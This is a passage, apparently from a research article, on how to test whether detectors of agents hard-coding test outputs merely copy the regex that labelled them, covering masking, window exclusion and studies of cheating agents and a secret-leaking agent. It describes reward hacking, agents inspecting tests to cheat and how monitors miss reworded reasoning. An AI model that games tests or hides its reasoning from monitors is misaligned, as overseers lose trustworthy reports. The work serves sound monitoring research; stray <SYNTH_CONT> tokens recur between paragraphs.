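The same test works on a model whose inner workings are unknown if the model's predictions are used as the labels. Hagmann and Riezler trained a neural network on all five inputs to predict whether an earlier patent was relevant. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on 500 new patents was 100%. A second network, trained without the citations, scored 75.9%.

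They then set all the citations in the test data to zero, and the first network's F1 score fell from 100% to 0%. This network also had the similarity measures as inputs and could have learned to use them, as the second network did, but the citations were enough on their own. A detector that had only copied a regex would fail in the same way on runs where the agent hard-codes outputs without using the words the regex matches.

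The liver score gave a similar result. A network with 45 clinical measurements as inputs was right on 98.1% of 80,671 test points. An additive model fitted to its predictions needed only bilirubin to reach a *D*² of 99%, so the network had in effect learned a lookup table for that one measurement.

Hagmann and Riezler point to an alternative in which doctors recorded each day whether they thought a patient had sepsis. These judgements agreed only weakly with the rule-based labels (kappa = 0.34), so a model that reproduced the rule perfectly would often disagree with the doctors.

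### Why the test is hard to use on text

Clinical measurements come as a short list of numbers, whereas a transcript can contain thousands of different words. Even with 45 measurements, Hagmann and Riezler narrowed the list to five before they searched. Five inputs have 31 non-empty subsets, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has more than 10^3000. A regex can also depend on word order, such as "special" directly before "case", which simple word counts don't record.

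Words also tend to occur together. An agent that mentions hard-coding will often also mention expected values and tests, so with limited data it's hard to tell which words the detector relies on. Hagmann and Riezler met a mild version of this problem with the kidney score, which depends on creatinine and urine output. Most patients with dangerously high creatinine also had very low urine output, so the data contained few cases that could separate the two. The best model still used only these two measurements, but its *D*² was 95% rather than 100%.

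A researcher who wrote the regex already knows the labelling rule and only has to check how closely the detector's predictions follow it. A near-perfect AUROC against the regex labels shows that they follow it closely.

A middling score is harder to interpret because it doesn't rule out circularity. When Hagmann and Riezler gave a patent network only the applicants' citations, its F1 score was 83%. The network without citations had reached only 75.9%, so some of the 83% came from the definition of the labels. A text detector's AUROC of 0.85 could also come partly from the label definition if, for example, the detector's input is too short to include every match.

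### Leakage and spurious correlation

Circularity resembles data leakage, in which a model is trained using information it shouldn't have. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) reviews several ways this can happen. The same example may be in both the training and the test data. Researchers may also use the whole dataset, including the test data, to choose the model's inputs. A 2017 study on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people made this second mistake. When other researchers corrected it, the model had no predictive power. The journal article, since retracted, had collected 254 citations.

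In these cases, the published score overstates how well the model will do on new data, and a clean split lowers it. A circular detector's score, however, accurately predicts how well the detector will agree with the regex on new transcripts, so a cleaner split won't lower it. The researcher's mistake is to treat agreement with the regex as detection of the behaviour.

Another kind of leakage comes from an input that should be unrelated to the label. Hagmann and Riezler mention a medical dataset in which patient ID numbers predicted the diagnosis, because the positive and negative cases came from different hospitals that numbered their patients separately. Deleting the ID column fixes this. Bilirubin, by contrast, is a legitimate measurement of liver function, and it predicts the label because the label's definition uses it. The word "hardcode" likewise belongs in a transcript and may be useful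 evidence.

Leakage and circularity overlap. One classification that Apicella and colleagues review has a category called label leakage, for inputs that map directly onto the labels, and a transcript that contains the regex match would fit it. They also describe leakage as a form of circular analysis. Removing duplicates or improving the split doesn't fix the problem described here.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in one dataset but not in general. If agents in the training data hard-coded outputs mostly on problems about prime numbers, a detector might learn to respond to the word "prime". Testing it on other problems would expose this, provided the labels were correct. The link between a regex match and a regex label, however, holds in every dataset because the match defines the label.

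If a new agent describes its actions less often, regex matches can stop corresponding to actual hard-coding, and a detector's score against the regex labels won't show the change.

### Weak supervision

Researchers have long trained models on pattern labels, often with good results. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely known system for doing this. Its users write labelling functions, small programs that either label an example or abstain. One such function looks for the word "causes" between the names of a chemical and a disease. Snorkel estimates each function's accuracy from how the functions agree and disagree, combines their votes into a probability for each example, and trains a neural network on these probabilities.

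Ratner and colleagues claim that the network learns to generalise beyond the labelling functions. They give an example from medical abstracts: "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration." All 33 functions abstained on whether magnesium caused the disease, but the network correctly classified the sentence as reporting a causal link.

*Adaptive Rule Discovery for Labeling Text Data* (Galhotra, Golshan and Tan, 2019) suggests how this can happen. It describes a classifier that represents words as vectors, with related words close together. After training on hotel guests' questions that mention "bus", the classifier can also pick out questions about "public transport". The system uses this to propose new rules, and a person looks at examples before accepting each one.

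Snorkel's results on four tasks show how much the network added to the combined labelling functions:

| Task | Functions: precision, recall, F1 | Network: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in abstracts | 78.6, 21.6, 33.8 | 87.0, 39.2, 54.1 |
| Pain levels in health records | 77.1, 72.9, 74.9 | 80.2, 82.6, 81.4 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 52.3, 30.4, 38.5 | 38.8, 54.3, 45.3 |
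| Spouses in news articles | 53.5, 62.1, 57.4 | 48.4, 61.6, 54.2 |

Recall rose by an average of 43% relative to the functions, which supports the claim that a model can go beyond its rules, but on the spouse task the network was slightly worse than the functions. Ratner and colleagues also report an average improvement of 132% over earlier heuristic methods, though much of that average comes from two tasks on which the earlier method's F1 score was below 18. More impressively, Snorkel's models came within an average of 3.60% of models trained on large hand-labelled datasets.

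All these numbers come from held-out test sets whose labels were not produced by the rules. If Ratner and colleagues had scored the network against its own labelling functions, it would have received no credit for the magnesium sentence, and many of the cases behind the gain in recall might have looked like mistakes. A circular evaluation is therefore flawed because it scores the detector against the rule that trained it.

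Regex labels also count every transcript the pattern doesn't match as negative, whereas a labelling function can abstain. A detector trained on regex labels therefore learns to treat hard-coding that the agent doesn't mention as honest work.

In another Snorkel task, the network couldn't have copied the rules, because the labelling functions used radiologists' written reports and the network used only the X-ray images. It reached an AUROC of 0.72 for detecting abnormalities, compared with 0.76 for a network trained on hand labels.

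Researchers still disagree about how useful weak supervision is. Zhu and colleagues found that on most of their datasets, a model trained directly on just over ten correct labels per class did better than one trained on thousands of weak labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues replied in *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) that those datasets were too easy. On two harder datasets, with 31 and 77 classes, matching weak supervision took more than 1,000 hand labels. Detecting hard-coding involves only two classes, as in some of the easier datasets, but its positives may be rare, as in some of the harder ones.

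Both sides score their models on correct labels. *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022) describes it as standard practice to assume that a small set of clean labels is available during development, so that the model doesn't fully overfit the weak ones.

A test set labelled independently of the regex doesn't have to be large. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), a study of text that AI agents left on a wiki, checked its regex classes on 400 of 309,235 sentences. Two language models labelled the sentences without seeing the regex labels, and the 63 disagreements were settled by hand. The study used this set to check regex patterns, but a similar set could also be used to test a trained detector.

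In the hard-coding example, the researcher read 135 runs to estimate the pattern's precision and recall. The same readings give an estimated AUROC of 0.78 for a detector that copies the pattern. The estimate would have been 0.83 if the researcher had found 5 missed cases instead of 8, and 0.74 if they had found 11. This range is wide for so much reading, but all of it is far below 1.0.

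## What does masking the matched words show?

A detector that has only copied the regex needs the words that the regex matches. In token masking, a researcher removes those words and tests how well the detector does without them. The detector reads the masked transcript, *x′*, but the labels still come from the original.

If a detector scores runs only by whether they contain a match, masking the matches would make it give all 1,000 test transcripts the same score, and its AUROC would fall from 1.0 to 0.5. Most detectors will score between those two values, and what such a result means depends on how the researcher masked the text.

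### How to mask a transcript

The mask has to cover whole words. The pattern for hard-coding matches only the first eight letters of "hardcoded", so deleting only the match leaves a stray "d", and a detector could learn that a lone "d" means a positive label. The mask also has to cover everything the detector reads. If the researcher masks only the agent's messages but the detector also reads the agent's code, a comment such as "hardcoded for the tests" would survive. Running the pattern again on the detector's masked input would find that comment but not the stray "d".

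The researcher can delete the matched words or replace them with a neutral placeholder. Deletion turns "I'll hardcode the outputs" into "I'll the outputs", and a detector that uses word order can pick up the gap. A placeholder preserves the word's position but is even easier to detect. Both methods alter only the positives, since a transcript without a match has nothing to mask. The placeholder therefore appears in every positive and no negative, so a detector trained on the masked text could score 1.0 again.

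The remedy is to mask the negatives too. For each positive, the researcher can pick a negative and mask the same number of words at similar points, choosing words of a similar kind, such as "rewrite" or "simplify" where the positive had "hardcode". Alternatively, the researcher can mask a longer list of related words in every transcript, including near misses such as "hard code" with a space. The longer list helps only if the negatives contain those words about as often as the positives do.

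Masking the matched words only in the test transcripts measures how much a trained detector relies on them. Masking them in the training transcripts as well measures how well the rest of the text predicts the label, because the new detector is never given the matched words. A researcher can also train a detector on masked transcripts and then use it on ordinary ones.

Removing any text can lower a score, so the researcher should also mask an equal number of random words for comparison. Belenky and colleagues did this kind of test with whole actions, such as a command or a message. In each transcript, they found the action whose removal most changed the score of their small network (the encoder). Deleting that action lowered the encoder's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.916, while deleting a random action lowered it only to 0.962, so the content of the deleted action evidently mattered.

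Belenky and colleagues then gave the same shortened transcripts to a language-model judge. With one action deleted, the judge scored 0.939 when it was the chosen action and 0.943 when it was a random one. The gap was 0.019 with two deletions and zero with five. They conclude that the encoder and the judge rely on the same signal, which seems too strong for differences this small.

### Masking for an activation probe

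Dropping the activations at the matched words doesn't remove the information from an activation probe's input if the text is left unchanged. The model still reads those words, and its attention mechanism carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In the sentence "I'll hardcode the outputs and run the tests", the activations at "outputs" and "tests" can contain the information that "hardcode" came earlier, so a probe can detect the word without receiving its activations.

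The researcher therefore has to mask the text before rerunning the model on it, so that every activation depends only on the masked text. This takes one pass per transcript because the model doesn't have to generate new text.

But the model didn't write the masked text, and its training data may contain few sentences with gaps in them. A change of wording alone disrupted Haralambiev's deception probe, and masking could likewise shift a probe's scores for reasons unrelated to the regex. The comparison with random words is therefore even more important here, and it makes sense to train a new probe on the activations from the masked text as well as test the old one.

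### When wrong labels still give the right ranking

Even if the masking has gone well, the regex labels are still wrong for 110 of the 1,000 runs. Training on them can still produce a detector of hard-coding, provided that the masked text gives no clue about whether the pattern matched, both among the runs with hard-coded outputs and among the honest runs. In statistical terms, the label *r* must be independent of *x′* given *Y*.

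Let *a* be the pattern's recall (0.60) and *b* its false positive rate (0.0375). For a run with masked text *x′*, the probability of a positive regex label is then

$$P(r=1\mid x') = a\,P(Y=1\mid x') + b\,P(Y=0\mid x') = b + (a-b)\,P(Y=1\mid x').$$

This is the earlier equation for the match rate, applied to one transcript instead of a batch. The probability of a positive label is 0.0375 if the masked text rules out hard-coding and 0.60 if it makes hard-coding certain. Between these values, it rises linearly with the probability of hard-coding, so ranking runs by either probability gives the same order. A silent run gets the same score as a matched run whose remaining text gives equally strong evidence of hard-coding.

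The detector's probabilities still need correcting. An output of 0.5 corresponds to a (0.5 − 0.0375)/0.5625 = 82% chance of hard-coding, so with the usual threshold of 0.5, a researcher would miss many runs that are more likely than not to contain hard-coding.

In 2008, Elkan and Noto worked out the case without false matches (*b* = 0), for data in which some positives have labels and everything else has none. Halpern and colleagues later applied the idea to medical records. They call a feature an anchor if its presence almost guarantees the condition and it is otherwise unrelated to the rest of the record. A drug prescribed for only one disease might qualify, if the choice of which patients with that disease receive it doesn't depend on anything else in their records.

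"Hardcode" is a poor anchor by this standard. The equation allows for the one in five matches that are false, but the bigger problem is that these false matches may have something in common. If many of the 30 honest runs match because the agent reported a hard-coded password, their masked text will still mention passwords and logins, and a detector can learn that these words predict a positive label. Agents that explain themselves at length also give the pattern more chances to match, so a detector could score higher partly by recognising long or wordy transcripts.

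### A ceiling for the masked score

The same condition limits how well a masked detector can score against the regex labels. Hard-coding occurs in 120 of the 150 runs with a positive label (80%) and 80 of the 850 with a negative label (9.4%). AUROC compares the two runs in each pair, one from each group. Let *A* be the detector's AUROC against the behaviour itself.

In 0.80 × 0.906 = 72.5% of the pairs, the positive run is hard-coded and the negative run is honest, so the positive one wins with probability *A*. In 0.20 × 0.094 = 1.9% of the pairs it's the other way round, and the positive run wins with probability 1 − *A*. In all other pairs, both runs are hard-coded or both are honest. Their scores then have nothing to do with their labels, and each wins half the time. Adding these up gives

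$$\text{AUROC against the regex labels} = 0.5 + \left(0.80-\tfrac{80}{850}\right)(A-0.5).$$

Menon and colleagues published this relation in 2015. A perfect detector has *A* = 1, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.094) = 0.85. If a detector scores 0.99 on masked transcripts, recognising hard-coding can't be the whole explanation. Something in the masked text must still reveal whether the pattern matched, perhaps a placeholder that only the positives contain.

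The ceiling is an estimate, because the 80% comes from a researcher reading 50 matched runs and finding hard-coding in 40. If the researcher had found it in 35 or 45, the ceiling would have been 0.80 or 0.90. A score of 0.99 would be suspicious in either case, but a score of 0.87 could be above or below the true ceiling.

A score below the ceiling does not prove that the masking worked. Suppose the phrase "expected outputs" often accompanies "hardcode" and survives the mask. It occurs in 60% of the matched runs and 10% of the unmatched ones, and is equally common in hard-coded and honest runs within each group. A detector that flags only the runs containing this phrase scores (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75 against the regex labels. Under the condition, the equation would convert 0.75 to an AUROC of 0.85 against the behaviour. The true figure is only 0.64, because the detector flags 80 of the 200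 hard-coded runs and 95 of the 800 honest ones.

The researcher can check for this problem in the runs already read by hand. Of these, 48 have hard-coded outputs, and the pattern matched 40 of them and missed 8. If the condition holds, a masked detector that wasn't trained on these runs should rank a matched run above an unmatched one about half the time. But with only 8 unmatched runs, chance alone could produce anything from roughly 28% to 72%, so the check would detect only a large failure.

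### Emoticons and seed words

Researchers were removing the text that determined their labels long before language-model agents existed. In *Twitter Sentiment Classification Using Distant Supervision* (2009), Go, Bhayani and Huang labelled tweets as positive or negative by their emoticons. They removed the emoticons before training, so the classifier had to use the rest of the tweet, and evaluated it on a separate set of tweets that they had labelled by hand.

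Dong, Wang and Shang (2023) tested the independence condition directly in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*. They studied seed matching, which gives each class a short list of seed words and assigns a document to the class whose seeds it contains. For instance, a review with the word "happy" is labeled positive. On their six datasets, between 11% and 32% of the labels were wrong. A common way to clean up such labels is to train a classifier on all of them and keep only those it assigns with high confidence.

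This worked badly, and Dong and colleagues tested whether the number of errors was the cause. They took the true labels and flipped some at random, matching the seed labels' error rate for every pair of classes. A classifier trained on the randomly flipped labels was good at picking out the correct ones, but one trained on the seed labels was not. The random errors satisfy the independence condition because they depend only on the true class, while the seed errors violate it because a classifier can predict them from the seed words.

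Dong and colleagues then deleted the seed words from the training documents. However many of the classifier's most confident labels they kept, those labels contained fewer errors than before. On *New York Times* articles in 26 categories, selecting labels this way raised the final classifier's F1 score by about 40 points pooled over all articles and about 20 points averaged over categories. These scores compare the classifier with the true categories, so the improvement isn't just closer agreement with the seed words.

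They also tried deleting words at random, for cases where nobody knows the seeds. If a document has *n*ₛ seed words and *n*꜀ other words that indicate its class, and each word disappears with probability *p*, the chance of losing every seed while keeping at least one useful word is

$$p^{\,n_s}\left(1-p^{\,n_c}\right).$$

In their collection of short news items, a typical document has about 27 useful words. With one seed word, the chance of deleting it while keeping at least one useful word is highest, at 85%, when *p* is 0.88. Although this removes about 88% of the text, random deletion often did better than deleting the seeds, possibly because it also breaks up the phrases that usually accompany a seed word. Random deletion may work less well on agent transcripts. If a transcript contains the matched word five times, the same *p* removes every occurrence only 54% of the time, and a single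 useful word is unlikely to be enough to recognise hard-coding.

### Court decisions with the answer masked

Masking can also test models that were not trained on the labels. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, asked nine language models to classify court decisions from five countries, for example by type of court. The correct answers came from official registries, but the text of a decision often contains the answer too. A French supreme court ruling, for example, opens with the words "Cour de cassation".

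Ovcharov first measured how well a plain keyword search performed. The search beat guessing the most common class in six tasks, and in those tasks Ovcharov replaced the class names, including their inflected forms, with a placeholder. This removed an average of 6 to 10 words per document. The search then did no better than guessing the most common class on any of the six tasks, which confirmed that the mask had worked. The models' accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and task.

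One of the tasks was to tell Dutch court rulings from advisory opinions, where guessing gives 50%:

| | Names visible | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 96.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8% | 52.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

With the names visible, nobody could have told these four models apart. Detectors with near-perfect scores on regex labels could differ just as much.

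Every advisory opinion in the data comes from the office of the Procurator General, and the mask left that office's name in place. According to Ovcharov, the models that still do well on the task use the name to arrive at their answers. Claude Sonnet 5's result therefore doesn't prove that it understands the difference between a ruling and an opinion. Accuracy after masking is an upper limit on what a model can do without relying on words that reveal the answer.

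Two other tasks show why the keyword search is no substitute for masking. On French court types, the search was right 84% of the time, but masking the names lowered the median model's accuracy by only 1.1 points. On Polish judgments, most models were only slightly more accurate than the search before masking, at 67–74% against 66.5%. An earlier version of the study cited this as a sign that they were just looking up the answer. But after masking, the search fell to 33% while the models still scored 57–71%, so they were not relying only on the matched words.

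Some of the losses came from the format of the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 18.7 points on Lithuanian court types, but without the names it also wrote more multi-line answers (226 instead of 89), and the scoring counted only the first line.

### A masked control for synthetic patents

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, masked both the training and the test text. They sorted patents into 64 categories of assistive technology, such as cochlear implants, and had only 165 real patents for training in their hardest setting. Adding patents written by language models raised the F1 score of BERT-for-Patents, a classifier pre-trained on patents, from 0.120 to 0.702. However, 79–91% of the synthetic texts contained the name of at least one category, compared with 50% of the real ones, so the classifier might have learned just to look for the names.

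When Yousefiramandi and Cooney replaced all 64 category names with the same placeholder, the F1 score was 0.654 with synthetic patents and 0.109 without them. Masking reduced the gain only slightly, from 0.582 to 0.545. Using a single placeholder is sensible because it can't reveal which category a patent belongs to. However, the mask covered only the official names and their plurals, so paraphrases remained in the text.

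The small loss offers limited reassurance, because most of the gain didn't require synthetic text. Repeating the 165 real patents until the training set was as large as the one with synthetic patents gave an F1 score of 0.678. The synthetic patents added only 0.024 to that, half of what the classifier lost through masking (0.048). The masked comparison used the 165 patents without repetition, so it can't show whether the extra 0.024 depends on the category names.

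In a related test, Yousefiramandi and Cooney removed the names from the instructions given to the language model that wrote the patents. BERT-for-Patents' score fell from 0.693 to 0.593, while that of a second classifier, ModernBERT, fell from 0.622 to 0.029. When they repeated the training with higher numerical precision and different attention code, ModernBERT reached 0.417, so about two-thirds of its loss had come from a computing problem. A large drop after masking is therefore worth checking for training problems before attributing it to the missing words.

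### Removing an agent's reasoning

Belenky and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to detecting hard-coding. They used Terminal-Wrench, a public dataset of agents working on command-line tasks, with some agents instructed to cheat. The labels record whether an exploit earned the reward, so they don't come from a regex. But the cheating agents often talk about cheating, and the dataset includes versions that remove progressively more of this talk.

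The first version includes the instruction to cheat and all of the agent's reasoning. For the second, the dataset's creators removed the instruction and had a language model rewrite the agent's messages without explicit references to hacking. For the third, they blanked the messages and left only the commands and their results. Judges read all three versions. Belenky and colleagues trained their encoder on the second version, tested it with the reasoning removed, and then trained another encoder from scratch without the reasoning.

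| Detector | Text it received | AUROC | Cheating caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Everything | 0.968 | 82% |
| Judges | No instruction, rewritten reasoning | 0.947 | 62% |
| Judges | No reasoning | 0.917 | 44% |
| Encoder | No instruction, rewritten reasoning | 0.947 | 83% |
| Encoder | Reasoning removed only for the test | 0.621 | 9% |
| New encoder | No reasoning in training or test | 0.763 | 23% |

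Masking the matched words lowered the judges' AUROC by only 0.05 overall, but it cut the share of cheating they caught at a 5% false positive rate by almost half. A monitor that has to keep false alarms rare therefore depends on the wording much more than one would infer from AUROC alone.

Belenky and colleagues point out that the encoder that scored 0.621 had learned from transcripts full of reasoning, so its poor result doesn't show whether the commands alone would be enough to detect cheating. The new encoder partly answers that question. It scored 0.763, so nearly half of the first encoder's drop came from the unfamiliar input rather than a lack of evidence. The commands that indicated cheating were ones for inspecting the tests, such as searching for files with "verify" in their names.

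Belenky and colleagues conclude that the commands carry a real but weak signal. The judges' score of 0.917 without any reasoning suggests that the signal isn't so weak, and that a small encoder trained on a few thousand runs misses much of it. The two sets of negatives differ, since only the encoder's included runs where the agent was told to cheat but didn't. Leaving those runs out raised the first encoder's score only from 0.947 to 0.965, so they probably don't explain the whole gap.

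The first encoder's score of 0.947 may also be too high. A language model rewrote the cheating agents' messages, but the dataset's description doesn't mention rewriting the honest runs. An encoder trained on both could learn to recognise the style of the rewriting, just as a detector can learn a placeholder that appears only in the positives. The judges weren't trained on these transcripts, so they couldn't have learned this. Rewriting the honest runs in the same way would remove the difference.

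Rewriting also didn't always remove signs that the agent had been told to cheat. Belenky and colleagues searched the rewritten transcripts for such signs, using patterns and a judge, and flagged 34.3% of them. Some still contained phrases such as "authorized Red Team QA Agent". The search was deliberately strict, so some of the flagged transcripts were probably false alarms. The researchers dropped all the flagged runs before training.

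### How wide should the mask be?

A mask built from the regex removes only the words the regex matches. If an agent writes "I'll hardcode the expected outputs so the tests pass", the mask removes "hardcode" but leaves the rest of the sentence, as well as a later remark that the agent will "return the values the tests expect". A detector can use the remaining words to guess that the regex matched. But those words are also evidence that the agent hard-coded the outputs, and the two uses cannot be told apart using the regex labels.

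A wider mask leaves fewer such clues. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) used models to predict which laws apply to a case from a description of the facts. Some descriptions cited the laws by number, as in "Sections 302/34 and 452", and courts write such citations in so many ways that any pattern for them would miss some. Pawar and colleagues therefore masked every number in the text. This also removed dates and sums of money, but they judged that these rarely matter for deciding which law applies.

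Masking even one word can remove evidence. Runs that match the pattern are far more likely to contain hard-coding than runs that don't, so a good detector should use the word "hardcode". A masked detector can't, so its score may understate how well a detector could do with the full text. Wider masks lose more evidence. Masking every number did little harm in Pawar and colleagues' work, but in the prime-number task it would remove the clearest evidence of hard-coding, which is code that returns 11 when the input is 5.

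## What does leaving out the labelled window show?

Masking a word leaves the sentences around it, and a detector can often guess from them that the word was there. Window exclusion avoids this by withholding the whole stretch of transcript in which the pattern matched, along with everything after it. It tests whether a detector can predict the label from what came earlier.

### Cutting a run before the match

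Suppose a run has 20 steps, where each step is a message from the agent with its tool call and the result. The pattern for hard-coding first matches at step 12. The researcher withholds step 12 and everything after it, plus the two steps before it in case the agent was already leading up to the match. The detector receives steps 1 to 9, and the run keeps its positive label.

The regex first matches at step 12, so it matches nothing in steps 1 to 9. A detector that has only copied the regex therefore scores 0.5, as it does after masking, provided that the regex search also included the task instructions and anything else the detector reads.

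With a two-step margin, a match at step 3 or earlier leaves nothing to read, so the test covers only runs in which the agent mentions hard-coding after step 3.

Excluding the window is easier than masking for an activation probe. Later text can't affect earlier activations, so the researcher can discard the activations from steps 10 to 20 without running the model again.

### Cutting the runs that have no match

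The researcher has to shorten the unmatched runs too, and there is no obvious place to cut them. Suppose three matched runs have their first match at steps 6, 12 and 15, which leaves 3, 9 and 12 steps. Three unmatched runs have 20 steps each. The table gives the AUROC of a rule that ignores the text and rates shorter inputs as more likely to be positive:

| Cut for the unmatched runs | Steps left, matched | Steps left, unmatched | AUROC of the length rule |
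|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 9, 12 | 20, 20, 20 | 1.00 |
| Halfway | 3, 9, 12 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.67 |
| Same steps as the matched runs | 3, 9, 12 | 3, 9, 12 | 0.50 |

The researcher gets the last row by pairing each matched run with an unmatched one and cutting both after the same step. The unmatched run should come from the same task and have lasted at least until the step where its partner matched. If an unmatched run ended at step 10, the agent might have remarked at step 9 that all the tests pass. A detector could learn that such remarks mean a negative label, because no matched run was about to finish at that point.

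Cutting every run at the same fraction of its length reveals how long the full run was. If the cut is always at a quarter and the detector receives five steps, the run must have had about 20. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured the effect with a published method for predicting whether a coding agent will fail. The method's AUROC was 0.630 when it received the first quarter of each run, but 0.566 when it received a portion of about the same size with a fixed number of steps. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614. A monitor in real use couldn't have this advantage, because nobody knows the final length while an agent is still working.

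### From "is it happening?" to "will it happen?"

Leaving out the labelled window changes the detector's task from recognising hard-coding to predicting it, which may be impossible. An agent might spend nine steps on an honest solution, see the tests fail, and decide to hard-code the outputs only at step 12. A perfect detector of hard-coding would correctly find none in the first nine steps. If most runs were like this, its AUROC would be about 0.5, the same as for a detector that had copied the regex, so a low score doesn't show that the detector was circular.

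A high score shows that the earlier text contains information about the label. But if the researcher trained a new detector on the shortened runs, its score doesn't show that the original detector used more than the matched words. The original may have used only those words because they were enough to predict the label. The labels also still come from the regex. Wordy agents are more likely to produce a match, and their wordiness is already visible in the first nine steps, so the new detector may be predicting that an agent will mention hard-coding rather than do it.

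### Reddit users who reported a diagnosis

Mental health researchers have withheld labelled text in a similar way. In *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, Yates and colleagues (2017) collected posts from over 9,000 Reddit users who said they had been diagnosed with depression, and from over 107,000 similar control users. Users counted as diagnosed if they had a post that contained a phrase such as "I was diagnosed with" and mentioned depression. Cohan and colleagues built a similar dataset for nine conditions in 2018.

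According to the Georgetown IR Lab, which distributes the 2017 dataset, its creators removed every post that a diagnosed user had made in a mental-health forum and every post with a keyword related to depression. The researchers had selected control users who had no such posts, so a classifier could have identified the diagnosed users just by finding these posts if they had been left in.

This excludes posts by topic rather than by time, so the user's other posts remain, whether written before or after they reported the diagnosis. The task is therefore still to identify users who reported a diagnosis. Posts about sleep, medication or loneliness also remain if they contain none of the keywords. These may be signs of depression, or they may only show that the user talks openly about personal problems, and such users are also more likely to report a diagnosis publicly.

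The control users probably make the task easier as well. None of them had posted about depression or in a mental-health forum, so the controls leave out everyone who discusses low mood without reporting a diagnosis. A classifier could do well by separating people who talk about their health from people who don't. Yates and colleagues' neural network had higher recall and F1 than earlier methods, but we can't tell from those scores how much of its performance came from differences like this.

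In the hard-coding example, the equivalent would be to compare runs that mention hard-coding with only those runs that never discuss the tests. It is safer to choose unmatched runs by task and length, regardless of what the agent talks about.

### A secret that an agent may give away

Studies of language models often cut the text just before the event being predicted. Most don't use regex labels, so they are better evidence about how predictable behaviour is than about circularity.

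The labels in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* come closest to a regex. In this experiment, an agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token, and has orders never to share it. A second agent keeps asking for it for up to 20 rounds. The target often refuses several times and then gives in. A call to the model counts as a leak if its output contains the exact secret, which is a random string. The label comes from a text search, but here the words are very nearly the behaviour. (In two runs, the target only wrote the secret back into the file it came from, which was allowed.)

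The probe uses the target's activations at the last token of the input, before the target writes anything. The study scores only calls from the target's first reading of the secret up to the first leak. The target can't leak a secret it hasn't read, and a probe can perfectly separate calls before the reading from calls after it, so including the earlier calls would have inflated the score. Calls after the leak are left out because the secret is already in the conversation.

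Position was another problem, because leaks tend to come in early rounds. A rule that rates early rounds as risky would score well without any information about the agent's intentions. The study therefore compares each leaking call only with other calls from the same scenario and round, where such a rule scores exactly 0.5. One commercial model that judged the text of gpt-oss-20b's runs had an AUROC of 0.86 over all calls but 0.40 within scenario and round. Its scores had followed the pressure on the target, which was the same for every call in the same scenario and round.

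The probe did much better within these groups, but only for the leaking call itself:

| What the probe has to predict | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| This call will leak the secret | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The next call will leak it | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| A leak in this round or the next | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| A leak at any point in the run | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The Qwen probe lost almost half of its lead over chance when moved back by a single call. The gpt-oss-20b probe didn't need any information about the agent's intentions to reach even 0.62. Nearly every call just before a leak opened the file with the secret, and a simple flag for opening that file did about as well as the probe.

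A separate probe on the private reasoning that gpt-oss-20b writes before each public output scored 0.93. Dropping all reasoning from the first exact mention of the secret onwards raised the score slightly, to 0.96. This is window exclusion on a small scale, and it rules out that the probe was just finding the secret in the reasoning.

The study also includes a check worth copying. In gpt-oss-20b's runs, the peer doesn't ask for the secret straight away, so in some calls the target has read the secret but nobody has requested it yet. On these calls, the probe's scores didn't predict which runs would leak later (AUROC 0.46). An AUROC well above 0.5 would have suggested that something about the set-up revealed the outcome.

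Even with the labelled window left out, the probe predicts only the label, which records whether the secret appeared, not whether the agent broke a rule. When the study reran the leaking calls with instructions that allowed sharing, the median change in the probe's score was zero.

### One hundred prompts and a shuffled label

The cut can also come before the response begins. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 prompts that conflicted mildly with common values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. The model asked for clarification in 42 cases and gave some other response in the rest. Other language models read the responses and voted on the labels.

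A probe then predicted the label from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Each activation vector has 8,192 numbers, so with 100 examples a probe can fit its training data perfectly even if the labels are meaningless. Jalal-Kamali therefore tested it only on prompts it hadn't trained on, and also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the labels and repeats the entire procedure. At the best layer, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 0.866, and none of the 200 shuffles matched it.

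The permutation test shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not where that information comes from. Jalal-Kamali trained another probe on the activations of a smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, that had not written any of the responses. This probe reached 0.72 on the same prompts. More ambiguous prompts are more likely to lead to a request for clarification. Since chance is 0.5, about 60% of the larger model's lead over chance was available from the prompt alone.

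The remaining 14 points could come from the larger model's choice of response, or from its better understanding of the prompt. Jalal-Kamali also pushed the activations along the direction that separates the two groups, which raised the share of clarifying questions on 50 test prompts from 40% to 86%. The direction influences the response, but it might do this by making the prompt seem more ambiguous. Running each prompt many times would help separate these explanations, because the response would vary while the prompt stayed the same.

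### Predicting the run or recognising the task?

Agent transcripts have the same problem. The instructions come first, so they remain wherever the transcript is cut, and a detector can use them to estimate how common the behaviour is on that task. An agent is more likely to hard-code the outputs if the problem is difficult and the tests check only two values. A detector that recognises such tasks can predict the label without any evidence about the particular run.

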